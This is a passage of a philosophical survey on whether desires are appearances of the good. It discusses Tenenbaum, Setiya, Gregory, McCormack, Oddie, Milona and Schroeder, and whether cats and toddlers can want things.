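Saying that the computer seems good to Scanlon explains how he can want it, but not how he could buy it while still judging that he shouldn't. Sergio Tenenbaum has a theory of both wanting and acting.

Tenenbaum holds that to desire something is for it to appear good from a certain *evaluative perspective*, within which it fits together with other things one desires. To an ambitious lawyer, for example, another evening at the office may look good, along with the promotion, the larger room and her rival's envy. When she thinks as a friend, the same evening looks like a waste. She draws on these perspectives to form a general conception of what is good, which may give some of them little or no weight. Tenenbaum identifies an intention, unlike a desire, with an unconditional judgement that something is good, where "good" means roughly "to be done".

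He models all this on belief, and thinks that desire is to intention as a perceptual appearance is to belief. In *The Basic Framework*, Tenenbaum (2007) says that the good is the "formal end" of practical inquiry, just as truth is the formal end of theoretical inquiry. Someone who wonders when the last train leaves is after the truth about trains, but truth isn't a further subject that she is investigating. Similarly, the good is what people are after in wanting anything, not one more thing they want besides money and company.

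Tenenbaum's handbook chapter *The Guise of the Good* contrasts this with David Velleman's proposal that all action aims at making sense of oneself. Tenenbaum asks why he shouldn't give up a bit of self-understanding for a lot of money. The same question is hard to ask about the good, because if the money is worth the sacrifice, taking it is good.

To believe that it is raining is to take it to be true that it is raining, but the belief is about rain. Tenenbaum thinks desires and intentions take things to be good in a similar way, so a person can want something without having a thought with the word "good" in it. Joseph Raz, by contrast, holds that people who act intentionally *believe* that there is some good in what they do. For Tenenbaum, an intention isn't a belief, so a person can intend to do something while believing that it would be better not to.

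Weakness of will, or *akrasia*, is acting against one's own better judgement. Suppose a student watches a whole season of her favourite series although she believes she ought to study for her exam. She not only feels like watching it but decides to. If that decision is a judgement that watching is good, she seems to be making conflicting judgements at once.

Donald Davidson tried to remove the contradiction by distinguishing two judgements. The student judges that studying is best *given all the relevant considerations*, but she also judges, without qualification, that watching is best. These judgements are consistent, but holding both is irrational, as we should expect of weakness of will. It remains puzzling how anyone could make so obvious a mistake.

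Tenenbaum's explanation adapts a distinction from Descartes. Someone following a proof in geometry sees how the reasons establish the conclusion and can't help accepting it. The next day she may remember only that there was a good proof, and then she can waver. Tenenbaum calls the first kind of knowledge direct and the second oblique. The student may have only an oblique grasp of her reasons to study. She knows that they are good but no longer has them clearly in mind, while the attractions of the next episode are vivid. So she concludes that watching is good from an appearance that she has already discounted, much as people sometimes go on believing things on evidence that they know to be worthless.

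Many cases of weakness of will seem to be like this. But people also appear to give in while fully aware of their reasons not to. A smoker may leave a cancer ward, where he has been sitting with a dying friend, and light a cigarette on the steps. Tenenbaum could say that even a vivid reminder isn't the same as grasping how the reasons bear on *this* cigarette. But then we would find it difficult to tell whether someone had lost his direct grasp of his reasons except by seeing that he had given in.

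### Satan, the guilty man and the badger

In 1979 Michael Stocker complained that philosophers overwhelmingly assumed that people are attracted only to the good. He and Velleman thought that people can be drawn to things *because* they are bad. One of Stocker's examples is a man who, in a fit of guilt, wants to make his own life worse. Velleman's is Milton's Satan, who declares "Evil, be thou my good" in *Paradise Lost*.

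Tenenbaum cites Elizabeth Anscombe's answer that we can make sense of what Satan sees in evil. Satan may condemn goodness as impotent and slavish, and value the freedom of a will that submits to nobody. Tenenbaum adds that Satan shows no interest in foul-tasting food, badly played music or boring activities, which are bad too. If badness as such attracted him, these should attract him at least a little. He seems to be after *moral* badness, or some other particular kind, and to see something good in it.

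This works well for Satan, but the guilty man might actually choose the foul food and the boring evening. We have to explain him differently, perhaps by saying that he thinks he deserves to suffer, so that his suffering seems to him to set something right. Gregory similarly says that Satan believes he has reasons to do bad things, and that the guilty man believes he has reasons to make his life go worse. These descriptions are natural, but described this way, the cases no longer help us choose between belief and appearance.

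Oddie answers that Satan can want what he *believes* to be evil but not what he *experiences* as evil, since on Oddie's theory wanting something is experiencing it as good. At most, Satan can be in conflict, wanting both what is evil and what isn't. Chappell (2007), in a review of Oddie's *Value, Reality and Desire*, finds this awkward and suggests that Oddie should accept that pure malice is possible and say only that wanting something *typically* involves experiencing it as good.

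Chappell's example is Iago, who says the daily beauty in Cassio's life "makes me ugly". (Chappell takes the line to be about Othello.) Iago sees this goodness and hates it. But envious people usually want what they resent in others, so Cassio's goodness may still attract him.

Accepting Chappell's weaker claim, that some desires present nothing as good, would be a large concession. Those desires couldn't be inaccurate, and we would need some way of telling which ones they are. They would include malicious desires, which we most want to call mistaken.

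Velleman also worries that the guise of the good makes us sound too earnest, since we do many things on a whim. Hawkins illustrates this with Frances, a young badger from a children's book, who likes her lunch to "come out even". If her sandwich takes twelve bites, her pickle must too, and her milk must take twelve sips, so that she finishes everything together. Hawkins agrees with Velleman that it would be absurd to say Frances believes this ritual has value. But it seems to her a good thing to do at the time, which is all an appearance requires.

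Actions that express an emotion raise a similar problem for the guise of the good. A jealous lover might smash a picture of his beloved even though he sees nothing good in a broken picture. Tenenbaum replies that the *smashing* may seem good to the lover. That is plausible, but by now someone could suspect that defenders of the view will find something good in whatever anybody does.

### Setiya's doubt

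Kieran Setiya makes this suspicion more precise. He wonders what Tenenbaum means by saying that people *conceive* of what they want as good, if they needn't have any representation whose content is that it is good. Tenenbaum's comparison with belief is supposed to explain this, but philosophers disagree about what it means for belief to aim at truth. On one modest reading, it means that a false belief is defective. The matching claim would be that a desire for something bad is defective by the standards of practical reason. Setiya points out that those who reject the guise of the good could accept that claim without changing their view of what desire is.

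The doubt matters to whether desires can be inaccurate. A heart that doesn't pump blood is defective, but a heart doesn't present anything as true. If a desire for something worthless were defective only in that sense, it would be a bad desire to have but not an illusion, and there would be no appearance for its history to discredit.

Tenenbaum's comparison with imagining makes his view harder to defend. He says that his sense of "conceiving" is a weak one, and that someone who imagines something also conceives it, at least implicitly, as true. But a man who imagines that he has won the lottery hasn't made a mistake, and losing doesn't make his daydream inaccurate. A desire can be inaccurate only if it is more like seeing than daydreaming. Tenenbaum does compare desires with the Müller-Lyer lines and the bent stick, which would give him what he needs, but it is unclear whether he is entitled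 to that comparison if he has established only the weaker kind of conceiving.

Tenenbaum also argues that when we explain an action, we try to make it intelligible, and that we do this by showing what good the person saw in it. If someone says she is pumping water so that it can go another mile south, we still want to know why, until she adds that children there have no clean water. Setiya replies that we can also ask why something appears good to a person, and that Tenenbaum himself doesn't think the answer must always mention some further good. If a desire can be intelligible without that, perhaps an action can be too.

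Setiya also argues that a person can know what she is doing, know the reason that explains why she is doing it, and know that it is a bad reason. She seems to be acting intentionally, so the requirement that she see something good in what she is doing looks unnecessary. Tenenbaum replies that although we can explain her action by a reason we know to be bad, it doesn't follow that she can act on a reason she regards as bad. Similarly, I can say that you believe something false, but I can't normally believe something I regard as false. This reply is fair if acting is like believing in this respect, but Setiya doubts that it is.

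### How desires respond to evidence

Recalcitrant desires are the best evidence that desires are appearances. But desires often change when we learn something, which Gregory thinks is the best evidence that they are beliefs.

He describes seeing a trailer for the remake of *Conan the Barbarian*. The film looks thrilling, but he has read the reviews, his friends say it is terrible, and he doesn't much want to see it. The trailer for *The King's Speech* makes that film look excruciatingly dull, but he has heard it is fantastic, so he wants to see it and does. He thinks appearances stay the same whatever we are told, but in both cases his desire follows his beliefs about the film rather than how it looks.

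McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, argues that some appearances do change with what we learn. He imagines two women, Giulia and Valentina, in a forest where all the trees belong to one species of eucalyptus. The young trees have round leaves and the mature ones have long, trailing leaves. Giulia doesn't know this and sees two kinds of tree. After Valentina explains, Giulia comes to see the round-leaved trees as young versions of the others. The trees now look different to her, so she isn't just inferring from a rule that they are the same species.

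McCormack thinks that desires change in a similar way. Suppose a woman wants a cup of coffee. Her beliefs, memories and imagination supply a picture of drinking it, including its warmth, its taste and the lift from the caffeine. A capacity to feel the value of things then picks out what is good in that picture, and the coffee seems good to her. When she remembers that she has just brushed her teeth, she pictures coffee mixed with mint instead, and the desire will probably fade. She hasn't reasoned her way directly from one desire to another, but the change didn't merely happen to her either, because she can say why she no longer wants the coffee.

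The capacity can also go wrong. She may be so used to imagining coffee as delicious that she still wants a third cup when she knows it will make her sick. McCormack suggests that desires for bodily pleasures are especially likely to persist despite what we know because our nervous systems make us quick to respond to those pleasures. The belief view does not obviously predict this.

More generally, McCormack thinks Gregory makes desires too responsive to evidence. We expect someone who learns that a shop is shut to stop believing it is open, but we don't expect someone who learns that another biscuit would do her no good to stop wanting it straight away. Gregory can point out that beliefs are sometimes stubborn too, and that beliefs about reasons are more prone to irrationality than other beliefs. McCormack replies that desires are less responsive to evidence than even beliefs about reasons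 generally are. Gregory could attribute the difference to a desire's power to motivate, but he would then need a separate account of how reasoning controls that power. Part of his theory's appeal was that it explained how reasoning controls our desires.

McCormack has the better explanation of the coffee, but he has more trouble explaining the films. He holds that evidence changes a desire by changing how the person pictures the thing, as the toothpaste changed the taste. A friend who says only that *The King's Speech* is fantastic hasn't told Gregory anything about what it is like. Gregory may still picture a dull film about a king with a stammer, and yet he wants to go.

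One answer is that Gregory wants to spend the evening watching something good, and wants to see this film only because he has heard that it is good. Hawkins limits her claim about appearances in roughly this way, to desires that simply strike us, and allows that desires we form for reasons involve a different kind of evaluation. Gregory's complaint about splitting desire in two also applies here. But his two evenings at the cinema seem different from the mother's moment at the bath. He could have given up wanting to see *The King's Speech* if his friends had told him that they were joking, whereas the mother wanted to drown her baby even though she already judged that it would be bad.

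## The demon who demands admiration: what makes a desire accurate

The exhausted mother in Watson's example wanted, for a moment, to drown her baby. If wanting something is a matter of its seeming good, her desire was inaccurate, because drowning the baby wouldn't have been good. But people who say something was wrong with her desire may instead mean that she ought not to have had it, or that it is a bad desire for anyone to have. In his chapter in Lauria and Deonna's volume, Graham Oddie uses the example of a demon to distinguish accuracy from these other standards.

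The demon will destroy the world unless you admire him, so it seems that you ought to admire him if you can. Yet there is nothing admirable about him, and his threat only makes him more contemptible.

### Three meanings of "fitting"

The demon makes trouble for a natural idea about how values and attitudes go together. Achs and Na'aman, in *The Subtleties of Fit*, give two examples of the idea: a joke is amusing if and only if it is fitting to be amused by it, and an act is regrettable if and only if it is fitting to regret it. Oddie states the general pattern like this:

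Something has value V if and only if F(V) is a fitting attitude towards it.

F(V) stands for the attitude that corresponds to the value V, as delight corresponds to being delightful. Some philosophers add that a joke is amusing *because* it is fitting to be amused by it. Oddie rejects that addition and assumes only that the two sides of the pattern are true or false together. He asks which attitude corresponds to being good. In 1930, C. D. Broad cautiously suggested that it was desire.

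"Fitting" can't just mean "usual", because people often laugh at jokes that aren't funny. Oddie considers three other meanings, borrowed from Christine Tappolet's work on emotions.

You ought to admire the demon, but he isn't admirable. So an attitude isn't fitting just because you *ought* to have it.

An attitude might instead be fitting if it is *good* to have it. Admiring the demon would be good too, since it would save the world. Oddie also changes the threat so that it concerns goodness directly. The demon will now bring about the worst possible outcome unless you desire it, in which case he will spare us. Desiring that outcome would be good, but the outcome itself would still be the worst possible.

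Finally, an attitude might be fitting if it is *accurate*. On this reading, to admire someone is to represent him as admirable. The demon isn't admirable, so admiring him isn't fitting, however much depends on it. You may still have a duty to admire him, even though your admiration would be inaccurate.

Oddie adopts this third reading, but there is another way to deal with the demon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, some philosophers say the threat is not a reason to admire him, only a reason to *want* to admire him or to find some way of making yourself do so. Many others find this hard to believe, because the threat does seem to count in favour of admiring him.

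A. C. Ewing, and later Jonas Olson, distinguished the moral "ought" from the "ought" of fittingness. Morally, you ought to admire the demon, but it is fitting to despise him. Ewing explained the moral "ought" by what it would be fitting for other people to feel about you. So it would be fitting for you to despise the demon and for the rest of us to condemn you for doing so. Oddie finds a tension in this, but he can avoid it by saying that an attitude can be accurate and still do terrible harm.

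On a more serious competing view, fittingness is basic, and an attitude is fitting when its object *merits* it. A threat can't make the demon merit admiration, so this view handles the case as well as Oddie's reading does, without assuming that attitudes represent anything. Your admiration would be undeserved, like applause for a dreadful concert, but not false. Setiya's doubt about Tenenbaum was similar. He thought a desire for something bad might be defective without being an error.

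The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections to the accuracy reading. The first is that it makes the theory circular, because it explains what is desirable by what desire correctly represents as desirable. This doesn't affect Oddie's view, since he isn't trying to explain goodness in other terms. The second objection, that the reading relies on disputed claims about what our attitudes represent, matters more for him because he has to establish that desires represent things as good. The demon example shows that accuracy is different from obligation and benefit, but it doesn't show that desires can be accurate.

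### The formula for a desire's accuracy

If desire is the attitude that goes with goodness, Oddie's pattern becomes:

X is good if and only if desiring X is representationally accurate.

Goodness and desire both come in degrees, so Nora could be right that tea is good but wrong about how good it is. If she wanted a cup of tea more than she wanted her friend to recover from an illness, her preference would presumably be inaccurate, even though both things are worth wanting.

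Nobody can use the formula to find out what is good. Nora would have to know whether tea was good before she could know whether her desire for it was accurate. The formula also doesn't imply that people should try to have accurate desires. Oddie points out that it isn't obvious that true beliefs are generally better to have than false ones, and he takes the same view of accurate desires. An athlete who greatly overrates the value of winning may train harder as a result, and we may be glad of it.

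### Happy egrets with nobody to appreciate them

Oddie's second argument starts from a problem that Krister Bykvist raised in 2009. Bykvist describes a world that contains happy egrets but no past, present or future being able to favour anything. "Favouring" here stands for whatever attitude goes with goodness. He assumes that if something is good, it must be possible for someone to favour it coherently, and then shows that several familiar attitudes fail this test.

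Some attitudes *entail their object*, meaning that nobody can have them towards something that isn't so. Knowledge is one, since nobody can know that a shop is open when it is shut. Suppose favouring is another:

1. Someone favours there being happy egrets and no favourers.
2. Favouring entails its object, so there are happy egrets and no favourers.
3. But the person in the first step is a favourer, which is a contradiction.

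So nobody could favour this state of affairs, even if it were good.

Other attitudes entail only a *belief* in their object. In Oddie's example, Moe is competing for an Olympic gold medal, mishears the announcement, and is delighted because he thinks he has won. He hasn't won, so delight doesn't entail its object, but he can't stay delighted at winning once he learns the truth. If favouring were like delight, anyone who favoured the world of egrets would have to believe that nobody favours anything. She could perhaps believe this, but not coherently, because she would be favouring something herself.

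One might object that a world with nobody to appreciate it isn't good. Oddie replies that the same two problems arise however good or bad the egret world is. It must fall somewhere on the scale from very bad to very good, and some degree of favour or disfavour should go with its place on that scale.

Desire seems to avoid both. A woman who loves marshes might want the egrets to have had the world to themselves, although she knows they haven't. But many people would say that she can only *wish* for this, because people don't want what they know they can't have. A matching objection, which Lauria calls the "death of desire", concerns things people already have. When we get what we wanted, it may go on seeming good to us, but we no longer want it.

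Oddie answers that "desire" has a thin sense, in which to desire something is just to prefer it to its absence. He imagines Héloïse, who strongly prefers that God should exist. At first she is unsure whether God exists, and hopes so. Then an argument convinces her that God exists, and she is satisfied. Later a better argument convinces her that there is no God, and she is frustrated. Her hope ended when her uncertainty did, but her preference stayed the same throughout. The marsh lover has a desire in this thin sense too. This seems a fair reply, though it means Oddie's theory is about something broader than what most people call wanting.

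The egrets also raise a problem for the view that a desire is only a disposition to bring something about. Orsi's *Fitting Attitudes and Solitary Goods* reports Bykvist's argument that it can't be fitting to pursue, or be disposed to choose, what nobody could bring about. No agent could bring about a world in which there had never been any agents. So if desires were only such dispositions, desire couldn't be the attitude that fits whatever is good. A philosopher who thinks that Radioman wants radios to be on could accept this conclusion, since he never claimed that desires had anything to do with goodness.

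Andrew Reisner describes a harder case for the formula, in which something is good only as long as nobody values it. Suppose a remote valley is good now, but if anyone came to desire its existence, it would stop being good and her desire would be inaccurate. The usual answer is that valuers in *other* possible worlds could value the valley without spoiling it, just as we can value the egrets' happiness from outside their world. Reisner doesn't accept this, and the dispute continues.

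### The magnetism of the good

Good things seem to attract people who are aware of their goodness. In his 2005 book *Value, Reality and Desire*, Oddie used this "magnetism" to argue that desires are experiences of value:

1. When I desire something, it appears to me as needing to be pursued.
2. The good just is what needs to be pursued.
3. So when I desire something, it appears to me as good.

He later decided that this was a fallacy, because a thing can appear one way without appearing every other way that in fact amounts to the same thing. To someone looking before dawn, Venus appears to be the brightest body in the morning sky. That body is also the brightest in the evening sky, but it doesn't follow that Venus appears to this observer to be the brightest body in the evening sky.

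The argument could work if "good" meant "what needs to be pursued", because seeing that something needs to be pursued would then be seeing that it is good. But what needs to be pursued is what one *ought* to pursue, so this definition would bring back the first reading of "fitting". The demon can make it true that you ought to desire the worst outcome without making that outcome good.

Oddie therefore uses magnetism more cautiously in his chapter. He agrees that people often judge something to be good and feel no pull towards it, and he doesn't find that puzzling. He would be puzzled if people who were directly *acquainted* with the goodness of things were regularly indifferent to them or repelled by them. It shouldn't be a matter of luck that they aren't. If some of the experiences in which things seem good are desires, that isn't luck, because to have such an experience is already to be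 drawn to the thing.

This version isn't a fallacy, but it isn't conclusive either. Seeing a bear at close range usually causes fear, so it isn't luck that the two go together. Yet seeing the bear isn't the same thing as fearing it. Experiences of goodness might similarly cause desires without being desires. Oddie could reply that if the link were merely causal, it could fail, and a whole population could see the good and feel nothing. But it isn't clear that this is impossible, since some depressed people describe something similar.

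### Four requirements and one candidate

Oddie ends up with four requirements:

1. Our basic evidence about value must consist of appearances, not beliefs. (Oddie thinks that desires can supply such evidence.)
2. Many of these appearances must involve desire, or the magnetism of the good would be a mystery.
3. The attitude that fits a value must represent its object as having that value, as the demon case suggests.
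4. The attitude that fits goodness can't entail its object or a belief in its object, because of the egrets.

He argues that the simplest theory that meets all four is that the attitude is desire and that desires are appearances of the good. Any other candidate would have to involve desire without being desire, so it would be more complicated and people would have it less often. If people had it exactly when they had a desire, it would be hard to say how the two differed.

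The comparison isn't quite fair to the other candidates. The second requirement is only that *many* appearances of value must involve desire, but Oddie expects a competitor to involve desire every time. By that standard, desire is bound to be the simplest and most common attitude that qualifies.

Also, desire meets the third requirement only if it represents things as good, which is what Oddie is arguing for. Oddie can assume this in an inference to the best explanation, which involves supposing that a theory is true and seeing how much it would explain. But the inference will persuade only those who already think that *some* attitude must fit goodness in this way. Bykvist doesn't think so, and he aimed to eliminate every candidate.

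### Could an emotion do the same job?

Oddie admits that some emotions are also appearances that don't depend on belief. A nervous flyer can fear a crash even though he believes the plane is perfectly safe. But fear corresponds to danger, not to badness in general. Many emotions that correspond to good things also fail the fourth requirement. Relief and pride, like delight, depend on believing that something has happened. Hope doesn't, but a person can't coherently hope for what she knows to be false, so the marsh lover can't coherently hope that nobody has ever favoured anything.

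The best alternative to desire is probably Orsi's proposal, the pleasure of *contemplating* something. People enjoy daydreams and novels without believing in them, and we can enjoy the thought of the happy egrets without supposing that their world is the actual one. So contemplative pleasure passes the egret test as easily as desire does.

Contemplative pleasure does less well with magnetism, since a man may enjoy imagining a shipwreck without wanting any ship to sink. But it is doubtful whether shipwrecks seem good to him. If they don't, contemplative pleasure isn't always an appearance of the good, which would also count against it under the third requirement. So desire seems to have a small advantage.

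There are also good things that nobody straightforwardly desires. Chappell wonders why seeing that another person is good should make anyone desire *him*. Oddie says that when we seem to want an object or a place, we really want to stand in some relation to it, so someone who longs for Kyoto wants to be there. He limits his claim to states like being there, and allows that love or delight may be the right response to other things. So even if he is right about desire, desire is probably only one of several ways things can seem valuable.

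### Goodness or reasons?

Milona and Schroeder argue in *Desiring Under the Proper Guise* that if desires represent something about value, they represent reasons for action rather than goodness. On their view, when Nora wants tea, it seems to her that she has a reason to do whatever she thinks will get her some, such as putting the kettle on. They agree with Gregory that desires are about reasons, but they compare desires to perceptions rather than beliefs.

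Milona and Schroeder start from the rule that a theory of what a perception represents is acceptable only if normal, healthy perceptions of that kind turn out to be accurate, or if their errors can be explained as illusions. If a theory said that the experiences we have when we look at squares represent triangles, almost all of those experiences would be mistaken, which is a good reason to reject the theory. We also regularly misjudge the lengths of the Müller-Lyer lines, but that error counts as an illusion because it comes from a process that usually gets lengths right in ordinary rooms and streets and goes wrong on paper.

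They think that goodness fails this test. Shelly is about to run in an Olympic 400-metre final and wants to win. If her desire represents her winning as good for the world, and her rivals' desires represent their winning in the same way, the desires can't all be accurate, since it makes no real difference to the world who wins. This doesn't look like an illusion either, because Shelly's desire responds to thoughts of her glory and future endorsements, which have little to do with what is good for the world.

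Perhaps her desire represents winning as good *for her*. But if desires in general represent their objects as good for the person who has them, Kunal's generous desire would be a mistake. He hears that a friend of a friend is up for promotion and hopes she gets it, though her promotion does nothing for him.

Milona and Schroeder use an example to challenge the suggestion that selfish desires represent what is good for oneself and unselfish ones what is good for the world. During a winter when there isn't enough food for everyone, two women, Jasmine and Jacqueline, each want their own family to get the food. Neither desire is selfish, but they can't both accurately represent which outcome is better for the world.

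This conflict does not arise with reasons. Shelly has a reason to train hard, and so does each of her rivals. Jasmine and Jacqueline each have a reason to feed their own families. Milona and Schroeder compare this with a well-known puzzle in ethics. Most people think it would be wrong to kill an innocent person even to prevent two other killings. This is hard to explain if killing is wrong because it makes the world worse, since two killings are worse than one. It is easier to explain if each of us simply has a reason not to kill.

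Oddie has two possible answers. One is that things can look better or worse depending on where one stands, just as they can look larger or smaller. The other is that Shelly and her rivals want a way of being, *winning*, rather than an outcome. They all want the same thing, and if winning is good, all their desires are accurate. Milona and Schroeder also think that we desire ways of being, but they hold that only outcomes can be good. Their evidence comes mostly from grammar, and it would be surprising if grammar could settle this.

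Their rule about perception also conflicts with Oddie's claim that his theory is compatible with nihilism. If every desire were mistaken, the rule would count heavily against the idea that desires represent goodness at all. A nihilist might reply that people once had many thoughts about witches, although there weren't any. But those thoughts were beliefs, and it is less obvious that perceptions could be so thoroughly wrong.

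For most everyday desires, it makes little difference which view is right. If tea would be good for Nora, she has a reason to put the kettle on. The difference matters when nothing can be done to fulfil the desire. The woman who wishes that the egrets had had the world to themselves doesn't believe she could do anything to bring this about, so on Milona and Schroeder's account her desire needn't present her with any reasons. They could add that it presents her with a reason to *feel* something, such as regret, but they would then lose the close connection with action that made their view attractive. Without some such addition, their account makes her wish neither accurate nor inaccurate, whereas on Oddie's view it is accurate if a world of happy egrets would have been better than ours.

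## A hungry cat and a sleeping person: appearances without concepts or consciousness

The woman who wishes that the egrets had had the world to themselves can think about goodness in the abstract, but rats presumably can't. Timothy Schroeder uses rats to raise an objection, which Oddie quotes in his chapter in Lauria and Deonna's volume. Rats seem to want to get away from cats and to be around other rats, but they don't seem to represent anything as good. If rats can want things without representing them as good, it's unclear why people would be different.

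Denying that rats really want anything looks like saving a theory at the expense of everyday experience. Jennifer Hawkins argues in *Desiring the Bad under the Guise of the Good* against the view that only adult human desires present things as good. What we want changes as we grow up, but the experience of wanting seems much the same throughout, and this experience first led people to describe desire as evaluative.

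The objection is at least as much of a problem for the view that desires are beliefs. Friedrich thinks that believing something is good requires thinking that people have reasons to want it, and so requires some idea of other people as agents who can respond to reasons. A toddler who wants a glitzy toy has no such idea. Gregory denies that believing one has a reason takes anything so sophisticated, but even he has to credit the toddler with a belief, which seems to require more than an appearance does.

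### The empty bowl

Oddie thinks Schroeder's objection relies on the principle that something can appear to a creature to have a feature only if the creature has the concept of that feature. He tests the principle on his cat, Cloudy, who stares at an empty food bowl and meows at Oddie, confident that this will get it filled. The bowl surely looks empty to Cloudy. Whether Cloudy has the *concept* of emptiness depends on what it takes to have a concept, which is controversial. But if he has no concepts, then a bowl can look empty to an animal that lacks the concept of emptiness, and the principle is false.

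This removes one obstacle, but Schroeder also said that rats seem to lack any perception-like representation of goodness from which a concept of it could develop. Oddie agrees that he still has to explain how food could seem good to a cat, and he suggests two ways. On the content view, goodness is part of what a desire represents, while on the attitude view it belongs to the way the desire presents its object.

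### Goodness as something represented

People can see many more shades of colour than they have concepts for. Someone choosing between two nearly identical white paints may see that they differ, although she has no concept of either shade that she could still use once the paints were out of sight. Her experience has *non-conceptual content*, meaning that it represents the paint as a certain shade without her having a concept of that shade. We presumably get our colour concepts from experiences like this, together with our ability to tell colours apart and notice which are alike.

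Oddie suggests that desire and aversion are related to the concepts of good and bad in the same way. If so, Cloudy can experience the bowl's emptiness as unsatisfactory without thinking about what is satisfactory. A child has many such experiences and later acquires the concept of good from them.

Hawkins had worked out a similar idea in more detail. Gloria, the little sister of Frances the badger in the children's books, can hardly speak but wants many things. David Velleman had pointed out that we seem to teach children what "good" means by training desires they already have, so those desires can't depend on the concept.

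Hawkins borrows a model from José Luis Bermúdez's work on how infants see physical objects. Experimenters let infants get used to a display and then made it look as if one solid object had passed through another. The infants looked surprised. They evidently expected solid things to behave in certain ways, but they couldn't think about why they expected this or whether they were right. Bermúdez concludes that they have something simpler than the concept of a physical object, and Hawkins calls this a proto-concept.

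She suggests that feelings might have a similar structure. Some time after a child begins to perceive separate objects, some of her responses begin to feel right for particular things, as reaching might feel right for a biscuit. Hawkins calls this experience an "evaluative impression" and thinks that adults have it too. Such an impression would explain how something about drowning her baby could seem good to the exhausted mother in Watson's example without her ever classing it as good.

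Hawkins thinks that newborns have drives and reflexes but no desires in her sense, because they can't yet focus on an object. Friedrich imagines a simple organism that can represent only what it is currently perceiving. It might enjoy things, but he thinks it couldn't want anything, because wanting requires some grasp of the difference between how things are and how they could be. Cloudy, who expects his meowing to get his bowl filled, seems to meet both requirements.

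On the content view, it is easy to say what would make Cloudy's desire accurate. The desire represents a full bowl as good, so it is accurate if a full bowl would be good, just as his experience of the bowl as empty is accurate if the bowl is empty.

It is harder to find evidence that animals or toddlers have appearances like this. The infants' surprise was informative because they showed it when objects broke the rules. If Gloria reaches for biscuits and pushes spinach away, she is sorting things into two kinds, but she would do the same if she were merely disposed to approach some things and avoid others. Disappointment looks like more promising evidence. A child who grabs a slice of lemon and then pulls a face seems to have discovered that she was wrong about something, though perhaps only about how it would taste. So the content view explains how something could seem good to a creature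 without the concept of good, but it doesn't show that this ever happens.

### Goodness as a way of presenting

Oddie's other suggestion is that experiences may differ in how they present something rather than in what they represent. A ball can look round, feel round or, to an animal that finds its way by echoes, sound round, and all three experiences present the ball as round. Similarly, when Cloudy sees a full bowl, his experience presents the bowl's being full as a fact, and when he wants a full bowl, his desire presents the bowl's being full as good. He doesn't represent goodness, so he doesn't need a concept of it.

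The nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano had a theory of this kind. He thought that every mental state presents something either as existing, in which case we accept or reject its existence, or as good, in which case we love or hate it. Oddie credits Friedrich and Federico Lauria with developing the idea for desire, and finds a hint of it in Stampe.

Boswell (2018), in *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good*, explains the view's appeal by comparing desire with belief. Truth can't always be part of *what* we believe. If believing that it is raining required believing that it is true that it is raining, that second belief would require a third, and so on without end. So truth seems to belong to the attitude of believing. Desire looks similar, because someone moved to feed her cat is trying to get the cat fed, not to make it good that the cat is fed.

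The attitude view's implications for accuracy are less clear. On this view, the content of Cloudy's desire is only that his bowl is full, which is false when he is hungry and complaining. For his desire to be accurate anyway, the attitude has to supply the standard. Attitudes can do this, as Friedrich illustrates by contrasting believing that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* with merely entertaining the thought. If someone else wrote the play, the believer is wrong but the person entertaining the thought isn't, although the content is the same. So we need to know whether wanting is like believing in this respect or like entertaining a thought.

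Supporters of the view disagree about whether desires can be mistaken. Oddie thinks that desires present their objects as good and can be wrong about them. Lauria thinks that they present their objects as what *ought to be*, so presumably a desire would be accurate if its object ought to be. Friedrich says that, strictly speaking, desires have no correctness conditions at all. In his view, a felt need doesn't exactly present its object as good or as what ought to be, because those descriptions suit the contents of thoughts better than they suit feelings. Someone could therefore accept the attitude view, allow that Cloudy evaluates his dinner, and still deny that he could be mistaken about it.

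### Two arguments for the content view

Kael McCormack's *What is the attitude of desire?* defends the content view, on which a desire for coffee presents it as *true* that coffee is good. On the attitude view, the desire's content includes no evaluation of coffee, and the attitude itself presents coffee as *good*.

McCormack's objection concerns what wanting feels like. The way it feels to want a cup of coffee seems closely connected to the coffee's seeming good. He argues that the attitude view must either deny this connection, which is implausible, or explain it by introducing new kinds of mental item that we have little other reason to believe in. He claims only that this tips the balance of argument against the attitude view as the debate now stands.

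Friedrich could reply that there is another reason to believe in such ways of presenting things, since he argues that pleasure is one too. The same taste can delight a person on one occasion and disgust her on another. These experiences feel very different, so the feeling can't just be part of what she tastes. If he is right about pleasure, it isn't far-fetched to say the same about desire. But on Friedrich's version of the attitude view, desires can't be accurate. A supporter who wanted to use his reply and still hold that desires can be accurate would have to explain how a feeling that isn't part of any content could be right or wrong about something.

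Boswell's argument starts from a real case. A man called Dave was walking down a quiet street one night when he saw a car coming. It occurred to him that he should kneel in the road and be hit. This "seemed to make perfect sense", so he knelt. The car stopped just in front of him, and the driver demanded to know what he was doing. Dave had no answer, and twenty-five years later he still didn't have one.

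Kieran Setiya objected that seeing an action as good isn't enough to make it intelligible to the person who does it, and Boswell thinks Dave's case supports this objection. For an action to make sense to someone, she has to see a more specific good in it, such as fun or relief. Boswell thinks this puts the attitude view in a dilemma. If its supporters include a specific good in their description of motivation, they are pushed towards putting goodness into the content. If they don't, they can't explain how people know the point of their actions.

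A supporter might answer that a desire's content can include a specific feature, such as the warmth of the coffee, while the attitude makes that feature attractive. But the drinker can also tell that the warmth counts in favour of the coffee and the colour of the cup doesn't. It is hard to see how she could know this if nothing in her mind is about the warmth being good.

Boswell is discussing people who act for reasons, in the sense that they could say why they acted if asked. Cloudy can't do that, so the attitude view might still be true of him. But if it were true only of cats, human desires would differ in kind from animal ones, and Schroeder's objection relies on the thought that they don't. Boswell is optimistic that motivation can have non-conceptual evaluative content, although he doubts that desires are appearances of the good.

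### What hunger is for

A cat's hunger may represent fish only as fish and send the cat towards it. To show that the hunger represents fish as *good*, the content view needs some fact about the cat that makes this so, and one candidate is the function of hunger.

Shaw (2021), in *Desire and What It's Rational to Do*, develops an account, based on biological function, of what Shaw calls basic desires. These simply come over us and aren't for the sake of anything else, like young Uma's desire for the ice cream at a restaurant. Shaw thinks Uma's desire can make it rational for her to choose ice cream, just as an adult's could, even if she can't yet think about reasons. Shaw objects that, on the content view, desires can make choices rational only for people who have the concept of a reason. Oddie and Hawkins would deny that, since on their versions the content needn't be conceptual. But Shaw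 also complains that supporters of the attitude view haven't explained what it is to present something as good, or how this differs from presenting it as true that the thing is good.

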